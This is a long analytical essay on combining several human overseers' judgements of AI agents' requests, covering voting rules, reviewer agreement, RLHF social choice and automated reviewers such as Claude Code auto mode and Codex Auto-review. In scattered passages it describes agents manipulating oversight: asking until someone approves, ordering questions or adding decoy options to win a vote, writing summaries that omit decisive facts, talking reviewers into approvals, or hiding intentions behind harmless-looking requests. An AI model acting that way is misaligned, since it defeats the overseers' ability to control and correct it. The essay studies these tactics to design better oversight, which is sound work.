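*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine AI models from seven developers on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. On 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made their nine votes worth about 2.2 independent votes. The majority was right 72% of the time, whereas Kohli predicted about 94% for nine independent votes. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases. Weighting the models by their measured accuracy added 0.2 percentage points to the accuracy of the combined vote. Dawid and Skene's method lowered it to 70.7%, although the method helped slightly on another dataset.

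People did better on the same material. Kohli estimated that ten human votes were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. But Kohli treated the annotators as interchangeable, and the "correct" answers were the majority votes of the same pool. Three colleagues in one office who follow the same policies may be more alike than those annotators.

Reviewers who vote secretly can still make the same mistake, because they may all read the same misleading evidence. For overseers of agents, the most likely source of such evidence is a summary the agent wrote. Suppose the summary leaves out the decisive fact and misleads everyone in 10% of requests, and in the rest each reviewer independently has an 89% chance of being right. Each reviewer is then right in about 80% of all requests, as in the earlier example. But the majority of five is right in 89%, instead of the 94% it would reach if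 all errors were independent, and no number of reviewers can exceed 90%. A firm would gain more by having one reviewer read the supplier's contract than by adding another who reads the summary.

Seeing other people's answers also makes errors spread. *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests AI agents in simulated workplaces, had pairs of people check an AI judge's rulings on whether agents had done what was expected. Before the reviewers saw the rulings, both members of a pair would have reversed 20 of them. That number fell to 6 after they saw the rulings and returned to 20 after they discussed the cases. Seeing an AI's verdict can thus suppress objections that two people would otherwise have shared.

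The firm should therefore have each overseer record an answer before seeing anyone else's. This is compatible with the earlier precaution against agents that keep asking until someone says yes, since the second overseer can see the first refusal after answering and then reconsider. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussion gives each person more sources to draw on but makes their judgements more alike.

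### When to ask one more person

A firm can ask one person, look at the answer, and ask another only if the expected gain outweighs that person's time and the delay, so it doesn't have to decide in advance how many people to ask.

Wrongly approving the overseas analytics service would cost the firm $10,000. If wrongly refusing it would forfeit a saving of $1,000, the firm minimises its expected loss by approving only when the odds that the service is sound are better than 10 to 1. If the engineer is right on this kind of question 95% of the time, the lawyer 80% and the manager 75%, their factors are 19, 4 and 3.

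If the odds are even at first and the engineer approves, they become 19 to 1. The firm could approve at once, with an expected loss of 5% of $10,000, or $500. Suppose it asks the lawyer as well:

- There is a 77% chance that the lawyer approves. The odds rise to 76 to 1 and the firm approves.
- There is a 23% chance that the lawyer refuses. The odds fall to 4.75 to 1 and the firm refuses.

The expected loss across both cases is $290. The lawyer's opinion is worth $210, far more than four minutes of the lawyer's time.

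Whether to ask the manager too depends on the lawyer's answer. If the lawyer approved, a refusal from the manager would still leave the odds at 25 to 1, so asking couldn't change the decision and is worth nothing. If the lawyer refused, the manager's approval would raise the odds to 14 to 1 and reverse the decision, so asking is worth about $185.

If the engineer had refused at the start, approvals from both colleagues could not have brought the odds close to 10 to 1, so the firm should have asked nobody else. With this procedure, the firm consults an average of 1.6 people per request instead of three. But it can stop too soon if it considers only the next answer when changing the decision would take two more. The calculation also assumes that people answer independently, so a lawyer's opinion is worth less than $210 if the lawyer has just read the engineer's reasoning.

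### Letting one objection stop an action

In the last example, the lawyer's refusal could override the engineer's approval, even though the service was still probably sound, because a wrong approval was ten times as bad as a wrong refusal. Many organisations build this asymmetry into a fixed rule that any one reviewer can stop an irreversible action.

Suppose three independent reviewers each approve 10% of harmful actions and refuse 5% of sound ones. The number of objections the firm requires has a large effect:

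| Objections needed to stop an action | Harmful actions that get through | Sound actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| Two (majority) | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Three | 27.1% | 0.01% |

An agent that can keep asking until somebody says yes is in effect operating under the last rule.

If 5% of proposed actions are harmful, the one-objection rule beats the majority only when a wrong approval does more than about 95 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. In the fraud tests of Alves and colleagues, a missed fraud cost between 3.5 and 88 times as much as a false alarm, so majority voting would be the better choice at those ratios. The one-objection rule is easier to justify for deleting the only copy of a customer database, where a wrong refusal causes a day's delay and a wrong approval might ruin the firm.

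The rule is also easier to justify if an objection pauses the action for a closer look instead of cancelling it, since a mistaken objection then delays the action by only a few minutes. Pausing is worthwhile because lone objections are common. Two people reviewed each task proposed for *CoworkerBench*, and when one judged a task unrealistic, the other agreed only 30% of the time. False objections also accumulate as the group grows, and with ten reviewers the rule would block 40% of sound actions.

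Requiring all three reviewers to approve an action protects against harm much better when their errors are independent. If each reviewer wrongly approves 10% of harmful actions, only 0.1% get through when the errors are independent. If all three wrongly approve the same actions, 10% get through, and the firm still pays for three reviews.

### How far experts agree

All these rules need overseers who are right more often than not, and whose errors differ. Measures of agreement give some indication, but raw percentages can mislead. If 95% of requests are sound, two people who approve everything without reading will agree every time. Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

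kappa = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 when people agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. Chance agreement depends on how often each person gives each answer. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists judged whether individual comments in reviews of research papers were correct. Two scientists agreed on 85.8% of comments, but kappa was only 0.28, because they rated most comments correct and would have agreed on about 80% by chance. Another index, which estimates chance agreement differently, gave 0.82 for the same answers.

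Reviewers of agents' work agree most when the questions are narrow. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), two people checked agents' software specifications against detailed criteria and agreed on 763 of 852 judgements (89.6%). The reviewers for *CoworkerBench* agreed on 90.4% of single checks (a kappa of 0.61) before seeing the AI's rulings. They agreed on only 73.9% of whole runs, because an agent had to pass every check to pass a run. Reviewers would likewise agree less often on whether a purchase meets six separate conditions than on whether it meets one.

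People can also agree that something is wrong but differ about the remedy. *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026) reports only fair to moderate agreement between two reviewers of an agent's findings. For findings about grants, one reviewer often corrected the source where the other rejected the finding. People also disagree about borderline cases. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), three experts judged how agents had handled statistical analyses. In one case, a measurement system scored 4.82 when the rule required 5. Two experts thought the shortfall too small to rule out the analysis, and the third left the question open.

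People agree least when nobody can look up the answer. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored 135 research proposals written by a language model, with four researchers scoring each proposal. When researchers who hadn't consulted each other compared two proposals for the same research question, they preferred the same one 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

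The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared the revised scores with those of the pair that had not taken part in the discussion, so partners couldn't raise the measured agreement just by conforming to each other. Overall agreement did not improve; it went from 53% to 49%. For judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence, it rose from 59% to 68%, although this figure is based on only 65 comparisons.

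For their final set, they kept 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale and was strongly confident about after discussion. They estimate, partly by combining scores from different people, that other researchers agree with these choices 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. Both figures come from pairs selected for being clear, so a firm shouldn't expect 77% agreement on whatever its agents ask.

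If two people are equally accurate and err independently, 77% agreement implies that each is right about 87% of the time. If they agree only 53% of the time, each is right about 62% of the time, and a majority vote would need about 25 reviewers to be right 90% of the time. A firm with three such overseers would do better to find out why they disagree than to rely on a vote.

Baig and colleagues used a language model to sort the reasons for disagreement in the discussion transcripts into categories. In 37% of cases, someone had misread the proposal or didn't know of relevant earlier work, or the text or the task was unclear. A short conversation can often clear up such problems. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. Those questions have answers, but researchers may have to wait years for them. In a further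 21%, the researchers gave different weight to a proposal's importance, novelty and feasibility. More votes on those proposals would show which priorities are most common among researchers, but wouldn't make anyone's judgement more accurate.

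## Combining judgements when people want different things

The three overseers may agree on every fact about a purchase and still want different things. Suppose the overseas analytics service would save the firm $20,000 a year, and everyone accepts that it carries a 2% chance of a legal dispute over customer records. The purchasing manager thinks the saving is worth the risk and the lawyer doesn't. No audit of the supplier can show that either is mistaken. If the firm takes a vote, the result depends on how many people with each priority it happened to ask.

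Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine people's preferences into one decision. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) apply it to the training of language models in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Developers usually treat the people who judge responses as interchangeable, and their conflicting preferences as noisy estimates of a single correct answer. The paper argues that when people's aims conflict, any method of combining judgements trades off some people's values against others', so developers should choose the method openly.

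A firm could object that its overseers aren't voters, because it pays them to apply the owners' priorities rather than their own. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls this the extension model, in which people who give feedback extend the judgement of a system's designers. (In the other two models, their answers serve as evidence or carry authority of their own.) OpenAI followed the extension model when it trained InstructGPT, and favoured annotators who agreed with its researchers. On this view, when overseers disagree, at least one of them is wrong, because the right answer is whatever the owners want. But owners have rarely said how much risk they would accept for a given saving, and where they haven't, the manager and the lawyer will probably fall back on their own departments' priorities.

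### A majority cycle

Suppose the agent can proceed with the purchase, delay it, or narrow the task by leaving customer records out. The overseers rank these options as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing manager | Proceed | Narrow | Delay |
| Security engineer | Narrow | Delay | Proceed |
| Lawyer | Delay | Proceed | Narrow |

The manager wants the saving and would rather have part of it now than wait. The engineer mainly wants to keep the records out. The lawyer would like to wait for a court ruling, but would rather sign one full contract than a partial one that has to be renegotiated.

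Two of the three prefer proceeding to narrowing, two prefer narrowing to delaying, and two prefer delaying to proceeding. So whichever option the firm chooses, a majority prefers one of the others.

The order of the questions then decides the outcome. If the agent first asks whether to narrow or delay, narrowing wins, and proceeding then beats narrowing. If it first asks whether to proceed or narrow, proceeding wins and then loses to delaying. An agent biased toward proceeding can get a majority for it by asking about narrowing and delaying first, even if everyone answers honestly.

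The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this kind of trouble isn't confined to majority voting. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, set out the conditions of his theorem. With three or more options, no rule that turns individual rankings into a collective one can meet all of these:

- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
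- The collective ranking covers all the options and contains no cycles.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
- The collective order of A and B depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Fair decisions are still possible despite the theorem. With only two options, majority voting meets every condition, so a plain approval prompt avoids the problem unless someone suggests a third option, such as narrowing the task. With more options, practical voting rules usually give up the fourth condition, which they can do in many ways. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known voting rules each pick a different winner.

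### The voting rule inside pooled training data

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, and a program scores each response so that the scores predict people's choices. Training then steers the model towards responses with high scores. A firm could use the same method to train its agents on a log of its overseers' past choices.

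Nobody in this process picks a voting rule, but Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the process follows one. The standard method assumes that

share of people who prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If people have different aims and the program has no information about who gave which answer, its scores rank the options by Borda count. An option's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another option, averaged over the other options. This result assumes unlimited data and a program that can give each option any score.

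Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that an option that wins more comparisons overall must have a higher score. At the best fit, changing one option's score can't improve the predictions, so that option's predicted share of wins, averaged over its opponents, must equal its actual share. Since the predicted share rises with the score, an option with a larger actual share must have a higher score.

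Take five people, three of whom rank the options A, B, C and two of whom rank them B, C, A. A first place earns two points and a second place one:

| Option | Borda points | Average share who prefer it to another option | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 2 = 6 | 60% | 2 |
| B | 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 | 70% | 1 |
| C | 2 × 1 = 2 | 20% | 0 |

A majority prefers A to B and to C, but B has the highest Borda count. Fitting the formula to these preferences gives scores of about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. These scores imply that 58% of people prefer B to A, but only 40% do.

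B wins only because C is on the list. Without C, A would win by three votes to two, although nobody prefers C to B. An agent that drafts the options could therefore change the winner by adding one that everyone likes less than B. Near-copies of an option can similarly distort the result, and language models can easily produce ten versions of one answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to options with close neighbours, but someone still has to decide which options count as close.

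Many developers first replace the answers to each comparison with the majority's choice and discard the rest as noise. Halpern and colleagues point out that this switches to a different voting rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. In the example, this would change the winner to A.

B may well be the better choice, because everyone ranks it first or second, while two of the five rank A last. Defenders of the Borda count value this broad acceptability, and critics complain that the method favours bland options over distinctive ones.

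Rankings also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users have high incomes and would rather not read about grants for poor students, so the chatbot learns not to mention them. Suppose the information is worth 10 to each of the 20% of users who need it and -1 to everyone else, because it wastes their time. Including it has an average benefit of 1.2, but 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method using only such comparisons can always rank options by their average benefit. They also found that the standard method does so if people's differences amount to the same kind of random spread around every option. People who treat disagreement as error assume something close to this.

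### Recording how far people differ

One response is to give each option a range of scores. In the simplest version of the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, the program learns a mean and a variance for every option, and

chance that A is preferred to B = Φ((mean of A − mean of B) ÷ √(variance of A + variance of B))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the overseers rate one proposal 9, 9 and 2 and another 7, 7 and 6. Both average 6.7, but the larger variance of the first shows that someone objects strongly.

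The method was tested on comparisons of chatbot responses in which some people had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, with no label showing which. The responses themselves explained only 53% of the variation in scores, compared with 89% when everyone judged helpfulness and 77% when everyone judged harmlessness, so the method detected the hidden conflict.

On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, standard scoring ranked the harmful answer above a safe one in 25% of cases. The best version of the new method reduced this to 13% by ranking each response on a pessimistic score, near the bottom 1% of its predicted range, though accuracy in judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. Without the pessimistic score, the new method did worse than the standard one, ranking the harmful answer higher in 31% to 32% of cases. The improvement came from giving more weight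 to possible objections, which is a choice about whose wishes count.

A variance also doesn't show who disagrees or why. Halpern and colleagues describe a 2025 method that instead fits a small set of scoring functions, each representing one coherent set of priorities. Together, the functions reproduce the splits in people's choices.

### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the designer specify whose judgement a system should follow. The system learns to predict how each annotator would rate a new item. The designer describes a jury, such as six women and six men. The system then draws many juries that match, predicts each member's rating, and reports the median jury's verdict and how the predicted votes split.

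Jury Learning trained a model to predict how individual people would rate the toxicity of social media comments. The training data had 107,620 comments, each rated by five people from a pool of 17,280. Annotators disagreed 35.9% of the time about whether a comment was toxic. When 18 moderators of online communities designed juries, they gave non-white people 2.9 times as many seats as the dataset implicitly did, and this changed 14% of the verdicts. On a scale from 0 to 4, the model's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts one rating for everyone.

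A firm with three overseers can ask them directly instead of simulating them, and predicted votes can't give people a say the way real votes do. The firm could still assign seats by subject, for example by giving the engineer two of the four votes on questions about data, but somebody would have to assign the seats.

Choosing who judges which item can also shift the result without anyone noticing. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, used people's past judgements to choose who rated which chatbot responses for safety. Everyone's recorded answers were honest, each person rated the same number of responses as before, and each response had the same number of raters from each gender. In one division of the data, a model trained on these answers flagged 72% of new responses as unsafe, up from 16%. In another, the share rose only from 0% to 5%, and in the largest test the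 effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Liu and colleagues could push the model's scores up by 3.6 points out of 100 or down by 3.5 when using ratings of hazards in road videos. They narrowed the range between these extremes by fixing some of the assignments in advance with a rule that ignored past judgements. The systems that learn whom to ask also use past judgements to assign questions, so they could shift a firm's policy towards one overseer's priorities without anyone intending it.

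### Protecting whoever is worst off

Another option is to judge each decision by its effect on the least satisfied person or group. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) turns this principle into a training objective: choose the model whose lowest average score from any group is as high as possible, minus a penalty for departing too far from the original model. Suppose the three overseers rate their options from 0 to 10:

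| | Manager | Engineer | Lawyer | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 10 | 2 | 9 | 21 | 2 |
| Delay | 0 | 6 | 10 | 16 | 0 |
| Narrow | 4 | 8 | 5 | 17 | 4 |

Proceeding has the highest total rating, while narrowing the task best protects the least satisfied overseer. These ratings are consistent with the rankings that produced the cycle, so measuring how much people care can break a cycle. But the firm has to assume that a 10 from the manager means as much as a 10 from the lawyer, which nobody can check. Protecting the least satisfied overseer also means ignoring everyone else's losses, however large, and the result depends on how the designer divides people into groups.

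The data may not support such a rule either. If half of all people prefer A to B, it may be that nobody cares much, or that two camps feel strongly in opposite directions. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per person can't distinguish these cases, but that two per person can, under fairly mild conditions. A firm that wants to protect minorities should therefore record which answers came from the same overseer.

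### Making the choice explicit

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should decide openly who gives feedback, in what form, and how to combine it, but they don't recommend one rule for every purpose. In one version of their proposal, several people rank the same responses, a stated voting rule merges the rankings, and only the merged ranking goes into training. In another, before each answer, a model predicts how a representative sample of people would rate the possible responses and uses those predictions in a simulated vote. They suggest that building several systems may be better if a group is deeply divided. The firm could likewise let two departments' agents follow different policies, unless the departments need a single contract with a shared supplier.

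Their paper is a research agenda without experiments, and later theoretical work has filled in some of it. Halpern and colleagues describe maximal lotteries, which choose at random, with probabilities set so that no alternative would beat the lottery by majority on average. With the five people above, the lottery always picks A. In the overseers' cycle, each option gets a one-third chance. Among rules that use only one anonymous comparison from each person, maximal lotteries come close to the best possible worst-case guarantee on average satisfaction. Deciding a large contract by lot would be hard to defend, but over dozens of small purchases each overseer would get their way about equally often.

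### Why people may misreport what they want

People who understand the rule may answer strategically. The three people who prefer A in the earlier example can move B to the bottom of their rankings. A then wins with six points, against five for C and four for B. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators have the same incentive, because the learned scores follow the Borda count.

Protecting the worst-off person also gives people a reason to exaggerate. If the lawyer rates narrowing the task at 1 rather than an honest 5, that option's lowest rating falls to 1, so the firm proceeds, which the lawyer actually rates at 9.

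*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies the general problem of a robot helping several people who want different things. In an assistance game with one person, the robot shares that person's goals but has to learn what they are. With several people, the robot might try to maximise the sum of their satisfaction or the satisfaction of the least satisfied person, but each person still wants their own goals to prevail. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that a deterministic procedure in which everyone always has a best strategy, whatever the others do, must either let one person decide or allow only two possible outcomes.

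Misleading the robot can be easy. Suppose it averages three people's examples to learn how much of a budget to spend on security. If two of them demonstrate 10%, the third, who wants 20%, can get it by demonstrating 40%. In a follow-up paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) showed that such a strategy is quick to compute even for long sequences of actions.

Their remedy is to learn from choices that have real consequences for the people who make them. Suppose three overseers each vote for one option, with ties broken at random. One overseer values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, while one colleague votes for the second option and the other votes for the third. An honest vote creates a three-way tie worth an average of 0.33, while a vote for the second option secures 0.4. If the overseer must also buy the option they voted for in their own next purchase, and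 cares equally about both outcomes, the dishonest vote loses 0.1 on that purchase and gains only 0.07 on the group's choice. Fickinger and colleagues calculated that this reduces the share of preferences for which a dishonest vote could be beneficial from one third to one ninth. For the firm, purchases that overseers have made with their own budgets are better evidence of what they want than answers to hypothetical questions.

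Some rules, such as taking the median, directly reduce the incentive to misreport. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one person thinks a response deserves a 3 and expects two others to give it a 6. If that person reports 0 instead of 3, the average falls from 5 to 4, which is closer to the 3 they want. The median is 6 either way, so they gain nothing by lying.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) extended this idea to training in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They proved that existing methods, including the worst-off objective, can be manipulated. With one of these methods, a single person could make the result almost arbitrarily bad by overstating a preference about something that nobody really cares about. However, with *k* people, any method that always makes honesty the best policy can, in the worst case, achieve only 1/*k* of the best possible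 average satisfaction, which is one third for three overseers.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose estimating each person's priorities separately and taking the median for each feature, such as price or data protection. People then have little to gain by misreporting their priorities, provided the system can adjust every feature independently. A firm choosing a supplier often can't do that, because the cheapest one may store data abroad. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes paying people in ways that reward truthful answers even when nobody can check them. Kleine Buening and colleagues think such payments are often impractical.

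This theory has had little influence on the design of agents so far. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that current agents still assume a single user and have no built-in way to distinguish people's roles or resolve conflicts between them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists strategic feedback as an unsolved problem. Three colleagues who work together every day may have less reason to lie than anonymous annotators, because they will need one another's cooperation on the next purchase.

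### Telling errors from conflicting aims

People who treat disagreement as error can reply that much of this theory reads too much into people's answers. An overseer who approves a purchase on Monday and refuses an identical one on Friday hasn't expressed two sets of values. If most disagreement comes from this kind of inconsistency, methods such as Dawid and Skene's, which estimate each person's error rate, are the better tool. Testing can settle part of the dispute.

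The first test is to ask the same person twice. If two people disagree with each other no more often than each disagrees with themselves, random slips could explain everything. For questions with two possible answers, and if slips are independent and equally common, the share of cases on which two people have different settled views is

(disagreement between people − disagreement with oneself) ÷ (1 − 2 × disagreement with oneself)

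The clinicians in *From Days to Minutes* disagreed with each other on 40.3% of cases and with themselves on 24.2%. If they had been choosing between two grades, these rates would mean they held different settled views on about 31% of cases. Their disagreement would then come partly from settled differences and partly from inconsistency. A settled difference can still come from an error, such as one doctor's habit of overrating urgency.

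Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, add that some answers don't reflect any view the annotator holds. One annotator gave the same friendly greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave two paraphrases of a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor harmfulness scores of 100 and 0. For prompts with equivalent meanings, 16.7% of paired ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100.

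They also examined 44 cases in which a person's ratings of the same exchange differed by at least 15 points. They judged that the person had no real preference in 57% of these cases and had made one up on the spot in 32%. These percentages apply only to answers already known to be inconsistent, and other researchers might have classified the cases differently.

Removing inconsistent annotators also changes the results. The less consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average, and excluding the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. It is unknown whether excluding them makes the trained model better. Even consistent annotators may disagree because they read the question differently, rather than because their values differ. If one always reads "helpful" as "informative" and another as "comforting", a clearer question would help.

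Few researchers run this test. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a finding that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing report whether annotators agreed with themselves. Repeating 100 requests would take each of the firm's overseers nearly seven hours. That would be enough to measure a 24% inconsistency rate to within about eight percentage points. There is also no agreement on how long to wait before repeating a question, and an overseer who remembers the first answer may give it again.

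The second test is whether a closer look or more information removes the disagreement. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rated 250 texts a second time. The correlation between their scores rose to 0.68, whereas no two annotators' first scores had correlated above 0.24. Some of the increase was probably chance, because the sample included texts on which they had differed widely, and extreme differences tend to shrink when texts are rated again. But each annotator's new scores also agreed more closely with the other's new scores than with their own earlier ones, so the two had probably come to use the scale in the same way.

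Other disagreements remain even after people review or discuss them. Annotators for *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments, reviewed their own disagreements. They had at first given identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and accepted differing answers that could both be true, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements came from different readings of a comment that each side accepted as reasonable. Discussion didn't raise overall agreement among the AI safety researchers whom Baig and colleagues studied.

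The third test is whether disagreement follows particular people, groups or roles, which would suggest stable differences rather than random slips. Ghafouri and colleagues found that neither demographics nor political views predicted who was inconsistent, which fits random slips. Liu and colleagues found indirect evidence of stable differences. In their experiments on the road videos, steering worked better by 4 to 5 points out of 100 when it used each person's own past ratings instead of someone else's. Past ratings must therefore help predict how a particular person will judge particular content.

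In the firm, however, roles differ in knowledge as well as priorities. If the lawyer keeps refusing contracts that the manager approves, the lawyer may care more about liability or may know more about it. The firm can find out by asking each of them how likely a dispute is and how large a saving would justify a 2% chance of one. If the lawyer says 10% and the manager says 1%, they disagree about a fact and should look at past disputes together. If both say 2%, but the lawyer would want to save $100,000 and the manager $5,000, more evidence about the supplier won't bring them closer, and the firm has to set the figure itself.

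## Letting automated reviewers handle most requests

A firm can also stop asking people to approve most requests. A prompt to let one of the 12 agents download a supplier's price list interrupts somebody just as much as a prompt to let it send out customer records. Advocates of automated reviewers want a model to handle requests like the first so that people have time to review requests like the second.

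People's responses to approval prompts give this idea some support. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, approve 97% of prompts about single actions but reject 39% of plans for whole tasks. A careful reader would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless, so the 97% doesn't prove that users are careless. But they evidently do object when a question covers something worth deciding.

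Frequent prompts also lead people to turn them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks disabled. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of people using the company's Codex agent had exempted whole classes of commands from approval. For these users, an automated reviewer would check commands that now run without review.

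People who use automated reviewers still keep some decisions for themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who checks every action by hand when an agent works on live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health doesn't let agents message other people without approval. The 12-agent firm could similarly require human approval for contract signatures and transfers of customer data.

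### How Claude Code's auto mode works

In auto mode, a second model reviews proposed actions in place of the user. It became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and Anthropic has since extended this to every plan. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes most of the process:

1. Fixed rules come first. As Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains, a user or firm can forbid some actions outright and require a person's approval for others.
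2. Reading and searching files needs no review. Neither do edits to files inside the project, because people can inspect and undo them later.
3. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including system commands, web requests and the starting of helper agents. A quick check answers yes or no and leans towards blocking.
4. If the quick check flags an action, the reviewer reasons about it before making a final decision.
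5. If it blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, control returns to the person.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its earlier commands. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that an agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and the results because an attacker may have planted instructions in a file or web page that the agent read. In the company's tests, including this material made the reviewer worse at catching agents that overstepped. Without it, however, the reviewer may be unable to tell whether the job an agent is trying to cancel is the one the user meant.

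The reviewer has more than twenty default rules for what to block, such as destroying data, switching off security logs or changing shared systems without review. The user can authorise many of these actions, but the reviewer reads authorisation narrowly. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" (parallel versions of a program) doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them.

Anthropic designed the reviewer never to approve some actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Firms can prohibit more actions, and the lawyer might add any transfer of customer records. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* names a few other actions that no mode approves automatically, such as deleting critical system folders. If the reviewer fails to reach a decision, Claude Code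 blocks the action.

### How Codex Auto-review differs

OpenAI's Codex normally works in a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses it can reach. It can act freely inside the sandbox and needs approval only to go beyond it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a separate reviewer agent that handles those approvals.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Commands, web requests, outside services, edits outside the project | Actions that would cross the sandbox boundary |
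| What the reviewer receives | User's messages and agent's actions | The same, plus the agent's visible updates and the results of its commands |
| Can it look things up? | No | Yes, but it rarely does |
| When it stops the agent | Three blocks in a row or 20 in a session | Three in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |

When Auto-review blocks an action, a person can approve one retry of that action. Auto-review still checks the retry and can block it again if the firm's policy doesn't let users override that kind of block.

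Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and blocked seven. The agent found a safer alternative in four of those cases and asked the user in three, so a person dealt with three requests instead of 720. The reviewer blocked 90.3% of artificial test cases in which agents overstepped. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer can't see harmful actions inside the sandbox, and that a model hiding its intentions could submit a request that looks harmless.

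### What filtering does to the load

The catch rate is the share of harmful actions that a reviewer stops. If every blocked action goes to a person, the number people have to deal with is

actions reaching a person = harmful actions × catch rate + harmless actions × false alarm rate

Suppose agents propose 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful. Auto mode stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's trial with 1,053 paid testers. If it does the same here and wrongly blocks 5% of harmless actions, a person reviews an average of 8.9 harmful and 49.5 harmless actions, or about 58 instead of 1,000. At four minutes each, the reviews take just under four hours instead of 67. On average, 1.1 harmful actions go ahead without anybody seeing them.

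About one in seven of the actions people see is now harmful, compared with one in 100 before, so they have more reason to read carefully. But if harm were rarer, with only one harmful action in the 1,000, about 51 actions would still reach a person and 50 of those would be false alarms, so people might go back to approving by habit.

A stricter reviewer catches more and interrupts more. Anthropic measured this for the quick check alone and for both checks together:

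| | False alarm rate | Catch rate | Actions reaching a person | Overseers' time | Harmful actions reaching nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No automated reviewer | – | – | 1,000 | 67 hours | 0 |
| Quick check only | 8.5% | 93.4% | 93 | 6.2 hours | 0.7 |
| Assumed example | 5% | 89% | 58 | 3.9 hours | 1.1 |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 83% | 12 | 0.8 hours | 1.7 |

Using only the quick check would catch about one more harmful action per 1,000 than using both, but would take 5.4 more hours of overseers' time. The extra time is well spent if the action would cost the firm $10,000, but not if someone could undo it in an hour. The catch rates come from only 52 real cases, so the 17% that both checks missed could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

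The table also assumes that people recognise every harmful action they see. Suppose they would catch half of the harmful actions if they had to read all 1,000 requests, and 90% if they read only 58. Five harmful actions would get through without the automated reviewer and two with it. If people caught half either way, 5.6 would get through with the reviewer, slightly more than without it. The reviewer would still save time, but it makes the firm safer only if people judge better when they have fewer requests.

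For the 12-agent firm, the saving also depends on what agents ask about. If half of their requests are approval prompts and the reviewer passes 5.8% of those on to people, each agent sends people 1.06 requests an hour instead of two. Three interchangeable overseers with a load limit of 60% could then handle 25 agents instead of 13. Even if no approval prompts reached the overseers, they could handle only 27 agents, because they would still have to answer the agents' other questions.

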